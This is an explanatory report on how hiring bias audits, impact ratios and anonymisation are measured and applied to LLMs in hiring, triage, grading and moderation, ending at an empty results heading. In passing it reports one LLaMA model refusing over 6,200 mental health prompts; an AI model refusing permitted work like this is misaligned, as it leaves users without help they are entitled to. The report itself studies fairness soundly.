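# Transferring bias audits and anonymisation from hiring to education, healthcare and content moderation

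## How bias is measured and removed in hiring

A bias audit tests whether decisions about people depend on their race, sex or other group membership. Researchers who study job discrimination use three methods: they send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name, compare the rates at which employers select members of different groups, and hide applicants' identities from whoever decides. Recruitment platforms now screen candidates with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and researchers have applied these methods to LLMs since 2023. Others have borrowed the methods and vocabulary of hiring research for work on grading students, treating patients and moderating online posts.

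### Matched applications

Ordinary employment data cannot settle whether employers discriminate. An economist with survey data can compare Black and White workers with the same schooling and experience, but employers know things about applicants that surveys don't record, and these could explain any gap. Some researchers instead sent trained pairs of actors to job interviews. The actors in a pair never matched exactly, and they knew the purpose of the study, which may have affected their behaviour.

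The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by using paper résumés. They ran a correspondence audit, a field experiment in which researchers send real decision makers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name. Such a signal is called a cue.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They adapted the résumés of real job seekers, swapping in schools and employers from the other city so that nobody's own résumé went out. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh,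 and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. To choose the names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names far more common in one group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome after this second check. For each résumé, they recorded whether an employer phoned or emailed to invite the applicant to an interview, which they counted as a callback.

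Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. At these rates, a White applicant could expect one callback for about every 10 applications and a Black applicant one for about every 15. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 percentage points, so the 3.2-point gap between White and Black names equalled the effect of about eight years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate more for White applicants (from 8.5% to 10.8%) than for Black applicants (from 6.2% to 6.7%), and the increase for Black applicants was too small to distinguish from chance.

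Assigning names to résumés at random allows a causal reading because the name is then the only systematic difference between the two groups. Across thousands of applications, the groups matched on average in experience, schooling, address and even features that nobody measured.

It is less certain what employers infer from a name. They may take Lakisha as a sign of social class as well as race, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. Some employers may not notice the name. The study also measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Its result describes a labour market and is weak evidence about any one employer, since 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for any applicant, while 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black ones.

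### From employers to language models

A counterfactual audit applies the same design to a model. The auditor submits one case repeatedly, changing only the identity cue, and compares the answers. For example, the audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is based on a 2022 field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names.

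1. Take a real job posting. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 entry-level US postings.
2. Write a fictitious candidate profile with education, work history, age and gender. Make two copies, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. Four such pairs per posting give 24,024 pairs.
3. Instruct the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether this candidate should get a phone screen. The model sees one profile at a time.
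4. Set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.
5. Subtract the percentage of "yes" answers for Black names from the percentage for White names.

Most pairs get the same answer twice and carry no information about the gap. The evidence lies in the discordant pairs, where the two answers differ. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 points. McNemar's test then checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce:

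χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With these counts the statistic is about 186. If names made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 only once in twenty audits.

The model version allows a more direct comparison than the original. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé under two names, so their comparison holds only on average. A model keeps no memory between separate requests, so the auditor can submit the same candidate under both names. However, the test is less realistic, because a one-word answer about a short profile is a small part of a hiring process. A different prompt might also produce a different answer.

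Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of how models respond to statements about social groups, three runs of the identical prompt produced at least one changed answer in 6.3% of 320 cases. Three wordings with the same meaning did so in 10.5%. A model's noise floor is how often its answer changes when the identical prompt is rerun. If a name swap changes 7% of decisions and a plain rerun changes 6%, the name has had almost no effect. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the problem, as Vohra and Ravikiran point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026).

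Noise distorts a gap like the one Gao and colleagues report less, because random flips add about equally to b and c. It matters most for an audit that counts changed answers without regard to direction. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, running every combination of name, résumé and posting twice. They used differences between two runs with the same name as a baseline for judging differences between names. They separate directional bias, where one group consistently gains, from symmetric instability, where a new name changes the evaluation but no group benefits overall. Symmetric instability can still keep an applicant from getting a job, and comparing group averages will not reveal it.

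An audit that finds no gap may have missed a real one because its sample was small or noisy, so it also needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. This usually combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference as large as the margin in favour of the first group and the other to rule out the same difference in favour of the second. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests human quality ratings for equivalence with a margin of 0.30 on a five-point scale. The choice of margin can decide the result. When *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared the average bias scores of American and Chinese models, the two groups passed as equivalent at a margin of 0.1 but failed at 0.08.

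### Comparing selection rates

An employer or regulator can also look at real outcomes. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer invites 50 men and 30 women to interview. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6.

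Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. For example, if five of ten men and three of ten women are invited, the ratio is again 0.6, but inviting one more woman raises it to 0.8, which passes. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb" for deciding where to look further.

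The same gap in percentage points also gives a lower impact ratio when positive outcomes are rarer. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a 3.2-point gap, which is an impact ratio of 0.67 because callbacks were rare. GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap would give a ratio of about 0.96 if half the White-named candidates received a "yes", and that is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The larger difference from a correspondence audit is that real applicants are not matched, so a low impact ratio may come from prejudice, from a test that excludes one group for no good reason, or from a difference in qualifications. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which arises when a neutral procedure disproportionately excludes a group and the employer cannot show that the procedure is job-related and a business necessity. The impact ratio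 is a first screen for disparate impact. It requires only records of who applied and who got through, and researchers have computed it over four million real applications. With fewer records, it can be too imprecise to support firm conclusions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Prasanna Tambe and colleagues found this when they used impact ratios in their own study of LLM hiring evaluations, so they changed names and pronouns instead.

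The legal standing of the rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race to even out results. The EEOC has proposed to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Experts consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) still advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact. Private lawsuits also continue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

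### Hiding identity

Anonymisation means hiding who a person is from the decision maker. The rationale is that people cannot act on facts they do not have. The usual way to anonymise a text is redaction, which means deleting particular words or fields, such as the name, photograph and date of birth on a résumé. The best-known precedent is the blind audition. Goldin and Rouse (2000) compared how orchestras treated female musicians before and after adopting blind auditions. Employers have since tried anonymous applications in field trials.

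With a language model, redaction takes one extra line of code, and it worked in a controlled test. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked for the better candidate. The models preferred the women. He then replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The models slightly favoured Candidate A, choosing it 52.3% of the time, but when he assigned each label equally often to men and women, every model chose the two sexes equally often.

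That outcome was close to guaranteed, because Rozado had instructed the models that wrote the CVs to leave out gender cues, so deleting the name removed the only cue a model could act on. Real résumés also contain proxies, which are permitted details, such as a language spoken or a club, that reveal a hidden attribute. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which reviews earlier audits, cites evidence from nine models that the prose of de-identified résumés still reveals demographic identity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) measures disparities that arise from sociocultural markers in anonymised résumés.

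Hiding an attribute from the decision maker therefore does not necessarily remove its influence on what happens to applicants. Another detail in the application may act as a proxy for the deleted name. Past treatment may also have shaped the record itself. If employers have long called back fewer Black applicants, some of those applicants will have shorter work histories, and a screener who rewards experience will pass on that disadvantage without knowing anyone's race. Conversely, a screener can read a name and give it no weight. A counterfactual audit can detect this, but only for the cue it varies.

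### What audits of models in hiring have found

Audits published in 2024 mostly reported penalties for minority names. One, cited in *Pain Management*, found that models' advice disadvantaged names associated with racial minorities and women across 42 prompt templates, with Black women faring worst. In another, hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern shifted with the prompt. A third ran 750,000 prompts on hiring and salaries and found an advantage for White female-sounding names. Vohra and Ravikiran list two exceptions, papers from 2023 and 2024 that found favouritism towards women and minorities.

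These results are now historical, and newer models behave differently. Gao and colleagues used the procedure above to test 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although the two smallest gaps are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's models moved from favouring White names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

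Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training on text, first overshot and then settled. Their data are consistent with that explanation but do not test it, and they had only one model from before the change to compare with later ones. Other teams have found similar small advantages. Tambe and colleagues tested 11 models and found that women and racial minorities were rated higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. However, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, cite a large 2025 experiment in which women's names scored higher but Black men's names scored lower when qualifications were comparable.

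The form of the question affects measured bias about as much as the choice of model. When the models Rozado tested had to choose between two CVs, they picked the woman 56.9% of the time, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. When the same models scored each CV alone, from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant difference. An employer could therefore pass or fail an audit depending only on which question format it used. The order of the CVs had a stronger effect than gender, with the models choosing the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Rozado cancelled out this effect by presenting every pair twice with the names swapped, but an employer screening real applicants would have no reason to do that.

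The most recent audits find less bias. Roy and colleagues tested four models on names that signal race and ethnicity, and on Indian surnames associated with protected castes. They found little or no bias, though the order in which two résumés were presented again changed which one the models chose. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models and found no statistically significant differences between groups after correcting for multiple tests. Neither result shows that a hiring system in use is unbiased, because its models may be older and its prompts different. But the evidence no longer supports a general claim that language models either penalise or favour minority names in hiring.

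### What the tools assume

All three tools rest on assumptions that are reasonable enough in hiring that researchers seldom spell them out.

Bias audits and anonymisation both assume that identity is irrelevant to merit. If applicants named Emily and Lakisha submit the same résumé, any difference in their treatment is an error, and deleting their names removes nothing the employer needs. If identity were evidence about the right decision, as a patient's age or sex can be for a diagnosis, treating matched cases differently would not necessarily be an error, and redaction would remove useful information.

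These methods also assume a single decision with a clear answer at a known moment. An applicant gets a callback or does not, and the auditor can count the callbacks. Hiring only roughly fits this, since a callback is one of several stages. The EEOC guidelines call for checking the result of the whole process first, and then its parts if that result shows adverse impact. A conversation with a tutor or a course of medical treatment has no single decision to count.

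Finally, the tools are designed for decisions in which being selected is a benefit. The four-fifths rule checks whether any group's selection rate falls too far below that of the most selected group, which makes sense when everyone in the pool wants to be selected. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged or selected, such as an unsuitable candidate whom the employer invites, and a false negative is a case wrongly passed over, such as a suitable candidate whom the employer doesn't invite. Applicants are harmed mainly by false negatives, so a low selection rate is a reasonable first sign of harm to them. In content moderation, where a post may be selected for removal, the harmful error for the person who posted it is the false positive, so the group with the highest selection rate may be the one harmed.

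## Impact ratios in job screening, and error rates elsewhere

An impact ratio depends on which decisions the auditor counts together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The applications pass the four-fifths rule when they are counted together, but many positions fail it when each is counted separately.

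### One vendor, 1,746 positions

pymetrics did not read résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each role, the company trained a model to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. An average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for a recruiter to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection.

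Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic, 53.3% from Asian and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 52.5/58.3, or 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

Bommasani and colleagues object that the hiring guidelines apply to each job separately, so they recomputed the ratio for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions at once. By this standard, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants, 47 of 883 (5.3%) against Asian applicants, and four against White applicants.

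These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives these figures as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are higher, as 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If applications from both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone through.

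A small invented example shows how pooling hides a disparity. Two jobs each receive 100 Black and 100 White applicants.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The warehouse job fails the four-fifths rule against White applicants and the finance job fails it against Black applicants, but the total looks perfectly even. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from Black applicants being favoured for the warehouse job. Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

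Pooling can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of every group and the finance firm selects 20%. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply to the finance firm and the rest to the warehouse, while 80 of 100 White applicants apply to the warehouse and the rest to the finance firm, the pooled selection rates are 28% and 52%, a ratio of 0.54. An auditor who saw only the pooled rates would look for discrimination in how applicants are selected, when the gap comes from where they apply.

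The pymetrics figures are strong evidence that a vendor can pass in aggregate and fail in many individual jobs, since they come from real decisions. They also bear on anonymisation, because disparities remained even though the models scored game results, without names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The records do not show why. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not compute error rates or tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions. The figures also do not cover language models that read résumés, which use quite different information.

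Comparing groups cannot measure another harm, which is the rejection of the same person by every employer. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. Some employers shared a model, so rejection by one automatically meant rejection by the other. Even different models used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. In the 83,000 applications studied by Kline, Rose and Walters, by contrast, the share of applicants rejected by every employer matched what independent decisions would produce.

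Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the simulation limited people to jobs that similar applicants had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Patients or students could face the same problem if many hospitals or schools relied on one vendor.

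### Choosing the unit outside hiring

Employment guidelines name the job as the unit of analysis, but an auditor in another field has to choose one. In a hospital, it could be the whole institution, a department or a single decision, such as admission to intensive care. If the emergency department passes over one group and the outpatient clinics favour it, the hospital-wide impact ratio can still be 1.0. A school system can pool all its marks or examine each exam, course and school. A platform can count all removals together or separate them by rule and language. In a combined count, spam removals could easily outnumber hate-speech removals and hide a disparity in the latter.

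The smallest unit is not always the best one to audit, because small numbers make ratios unstable and an auditor who tests a thousand fair departments will find some that fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions before correcting for multiple tests, and in 82 afterwards. They required a minimum of 30 people, which a rural clinic or a course with 20 students may never reach. An auditor there could combine several years of the same decision, which preserves the unit better than combining different decisions from one year.

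### Equal selection with unequal need

Even with the right unit, an equal selection rate can be the wrong goal. Suppose a hospital system offers extra care to some patients. In one group of 1,000, 100 patients need it, and in another group of 1,000, 200 do. The hospital selects 150 patients from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The first group gets 50 more places than it needs, while at least 50 patients in the second group who need extra care go without it, however well the hospital chooses.

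To detect this, an auditor has to compare decisions with what should have happened. Two rates do so:

- The false-negative rate is the number of people wrongly passed over, divided by everyone who should have been selected.
- The false-positive rate is the number of people wrongly selected, divided by everyone who should not have been.

If two groups have equal false-negative and false-positive rates, patients in either group are equally likely not to get care they need, and equally likely to get care they don't need. In the example, the false-negative rate is at least 25% in the second group and could be zero in the first.

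Equal error rates generally rule out equal selection rates. Let p be the share of a group that truly qualifies, FNR its false-negative rate and FPR its false-positive rate. Then:

selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 patients, and in each group it misses 20% of those who need care and wrongly selects 10% of those who don't. In the first group it selects 80 of the 100 patients in need and 90 of the other 900, which is 17% of the group. In the second it selects 160 of the 200 in need and 80 of the other 800, which is 24%. The impact ratio for the first group is 17/24, or 0.71. The tool fails the four-fifths rule although it has the same error rates in both groups, and under the rule the healthier group counts as the disadvantaged one.

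Even when the tool's error rates are equal across groups, a doctor should trust its recommendation more for the second group, where 67% of the patients it selects need care, compared with 47% in the first. If the proportion of patients who need care differs between groups, a tool that sometimes selects patients who don't need care cannot equalise this share as well as both error rates. The auditor has to decide which measure matters most, and that depends on whom each error harms.

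| Field and decision | Who suffers from a false positive | Who suffers from a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: invite to interview | The employer, who spends time on an unsuitable candidate | A suitable candidate, who loses the chance of a job |
| Triage: treat first | Other patients, who wait longer, and a patient who may undergo needless tests | A patient in urgent need, who may suffer lasting harm or die |
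| Grading: award a pass | A student who starts the next course unprepared, and anyone who relies on the qualification | A competent student, who loses a pass and perhaps a place |
| Moderation: remove a post | The person who wrote a permitted post, and its readers | The people whom an abusive post targets |

For an applicant, patient or student, the false-negative rate is usually the first error rate to compare. Hospitals often accept many false positives in triage, because an unnecessary examination does much less harm than a missed heart attack. In moderation, the two errors can harm different people. An auditor can group posts by author to find out whose permitted posts the platform removes, but has to group them by target to find out whom it leaves exposed to abuse. Which error counts as a false positive also depends on which decision counts as selection, so if software selects essays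 as suspected cheating, the false positive harms the student.

Calculating error rates requires the true outcome for everyone, including the people who were passed over. In hiring, that outcome is how well each applicant would have done the job, which an employer never learns about the people it rejects. A hospital can follow up patients it sent home, although any treatment they receive in the meantime changes the outcome. For grading, the nearest substitute is the judgement of several experienced examiners who mark the same script. A platform can have trained reviewers check a random sample of posts, both removed and left up, against its written rules. Examiners and reviewers disagree among themselves, so these outcomes also contain errors. The impact ratio does not require true outcomes, so it suits hiring better than the other fields.

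### A biased outcome: cost in place of illness

A recorded outcome can be wrong in a way that favours one group, and error rates computed from it will then be misleading. In the best-known case, American health systems in the 2010s used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined the algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

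The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. An auditor who took cost as the true outcome would have found little wrong.

But cost was a poor stand-in for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version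 that predicted health as well as cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

A counterfactual audit would also have missed this bias, because the algorithm had no input for race to swap. The researchers found it by comparing the algorithm's target with a separate measure of health. Targets in the other fields can also differ from what they are meant to measure. pymetrics trained its models to find people who resembled current employees, who are not necessarily the people who would do the job well. A grading model trained on past marks can learn the habits of past markers, and a moderation model can learn its annotators' mistakes.

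### Weighting fields by the harm they do

Since errors cost more in some fields than in others, an overall fairness score could give the costly fields more weight. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tried this with eight language models and twelve datasets from nine fields. They sorted the fields into three tiers:

- Severe harm, with a weight of 3: medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health.
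- Moderate harm, with a weight of 2: education, recommendations and translation.
- Mild harm, with a weight of 1: news summaries and general chatbots.

Content moderation is not among the nine. For most datasets, Mekky and colleagues ran a form of counterfactual audit. In recruitment, they matched 500 candidates with jobs, added phrases such as "Arab female software engineer" to otherwise identical résumés, and counted how often the model's decision changed. The rate ranged from 9.1% for Claude 4 to 37.0% for the smallest LLaMA model, but without a noise floor it is unclear how many of those changes the phrases caused.

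The researchers converted each result to a score between 0 and 1, where higher means fairer, and combined the scores into a weighted average out of 100. Claude 4 came first with 60.7, followed by o4-mini with 58.5 and GPT-4.1-mini with 57.9. The three LLaMA models scored between 41.6 and 44.2. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones.

Scores varied more between fields than between most models. o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 0.76 on both medical datasets and 0.25 on education. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations and 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias does not transfer predictably from one field to another, so a model that did well in a hiring audit would still need one in medicine.

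The scores exaggerate some of these contrasts. They measure how far a model is from the average of the eight models, so an average model gets about 0.5 whether the typical bias is large or trivial. GPT-4.1's score of 0.10 reflects a fall of 1.7 to 2.8 points in the accuracy measure when the prompt mentioned a person's sex, age or ethnicity. On one medical dataset of 308 questions, GPT-4.1 got a below-average 0.36 even though its accuracy rose for nearly every identity added to the prompts, because the method counts any change as bias, including an improvement. Refusals also distort the scores. One LLaMA model refused more than 6,200 mental health prompts, many of them about minors, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, although refusing to answer is a different kind of unequal treatment from a biased diagnosis.

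The most basic objection is that Mekky and colleagues chose the weights rather than deriving them from data. They count a biased medical answer as three times as bad as a biased summary, and they acknowledge that the tiers and weights are value judgments which users should adjust. They rank education below recruitment because a student will have other teachers and take other tests, but this is less convincing for a final exam that decides a university place. A field also counts for more if it has more datasets. Medicine and mental health have two each and together make up 44% of the total score, while education has one and makes up 7%.

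The weights made little difference. The paper reports that they substantially reorder the models, with Claude 4 scoring 76.3 before weighting. But the plain average of Claude 4's twelve published scores is 60.9, almost the same as its weighted score. Compared with the plain averages for all eight models, weighting only moves o4-mini past GPT-4.1-mini into second place and swaps the bottom two.

Weighting whole fields also does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. The accuracy measure for mental health counts both equally, although missing a suicidal person is much worse than checking on someone who is safe. A hospital or a school would learn more from separate false-negative and false-positive rates for each field than from a single score that combines medicine with film recommendations.

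### The ratio's legal standing

In the United States, the impact ratio has been losing official support since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion rejected the EEOC's guidelines and, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* for Courthouse News Service, would also limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer equally well. Under this reading, a low impact ratio would carry much less weight.

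Other agencies are also pulling back. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that such cases exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race. Less data may also be available, since a proposed rule from the EEOC (2026) would end the reports in which employers state the composition of their workforce. The reports remain compulsory until the agency issues a final rule, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

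None of this repeals Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Its guidelines interpret the Act, so withdrawing them leaves the Act's disparate-impact provisions in force. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the agency, argues on this basis in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Act still protects applicants from unfair AI screening.

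The Supreme Court may change the law further. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group, describes as a dispute over a Maryland county's race-neutral admissions policies. The case concerns middle schools, but according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the Court is likely to consider what disparate-impact evidence can prove, which could affect employment.

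New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers. If so, pymetrics could have published its 0.90 without mentioning the positions that failed. Employers also decide whether the law covers their software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

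The European Union regulates AI according to how it is used and does not prescribe the impact ratio. Its AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses, which carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. Hiring and education are both on the list, and the education entry covers admissions and the assessment of learning, including automated grading. The list also includes emergency triage in healthcare, while many other clinical tools count as high-risk through the law on medical devices. Content moderation is not listed and is governed by separate platform law. Under the Act as passed, duties for the listed uses would begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

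## One name-swap audit run in hiring, lending and medical triage

If a bias appears in a hiring audit but not in a medical one, the difference could come from the field or from the audit. Mekky and colleagues compared nine fields, but their datasets and questions changed from field to field. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran reported a study of 40,726 requests that used the same names, question formats and models in hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage. They wanted to know whether the format of a question can reverse the direction of a bias, as it had in a study of charitable aid.

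### The charitable-aid study

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, using 1.3 million GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns as a guide, and signed them with 40 names, five for each sex in each of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among several claimants.

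When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White claimants, or one place lost in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, which could be chance, and Black claimants showed no gap, so the reversal is clear only for Asian claimants. Names mattered much less than the reason for the need. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those who had caused their own.

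Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. A transparent set repeats one appeal under several names. A disguised set gives each name a different story and rotates names and stories across many sets, so the effect of a name shows up only in the averages. In sets that varied race, the median model split the money equally in all of the transparent sets and 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 in transparent sets to $121 in disguised ones.

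Lukk concludes that audits with identical candidates understate bias. The dollar figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they average the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation therefore produces a positive average even if names have no effect, except in the transparent sets, where equal splitting removes that variation.

### The design of the transfer test

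For their profiles, Vohra and Ravikiran turned to *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark with synthetic cases in all three fields. They used 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, none of which reveals race or sex. They combined every profile with each of Lukk's 40 names, which gave 480 applications per field and exactly the same qualifications for every group. Five current models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then answered in three formats:

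- Rate: score one application from 1 to 5.
- Decide: say yes or no to shortlisting a candidate, approving credit or escalating a patient to urgent care.
- Rank: put four applications in order of priority, with ties allowed.

The ranking sets (the researchers call them bundles) came in four versions, with 150 of each per field.

| | Same profile four times | Four profiles of different quality |
|---|---|---|
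| Names signal four different races | Transparent | Disguised |
| Names all signal the same race and sex | Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | Placebo |

In the disguised bundles, each race appears equally often at every quality level and in every position, so quality and position cancel out. In the placebo bundles, the researchers divide names from a single group into arbitrary subgroups. Any gap between these subgroups is a false positive, and its size shows how large a gap the method can produce when there is no real difference.

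Vohra and Ravikiran's one primary test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring changes direction between rating and ranking. Choosing it in advance prevented them from searching the results for the most striking comparison. They also planned 36 contrasts, covering four group comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's against men's) in three fields and three formats, and corrected the results for the number of tests.

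They took two precautions against concluding that a model was unbiased when the audit was too weak to detect bias. They planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. They also set the margins for follow-up equivalence tests at the effects Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions.

### Results in the three fields

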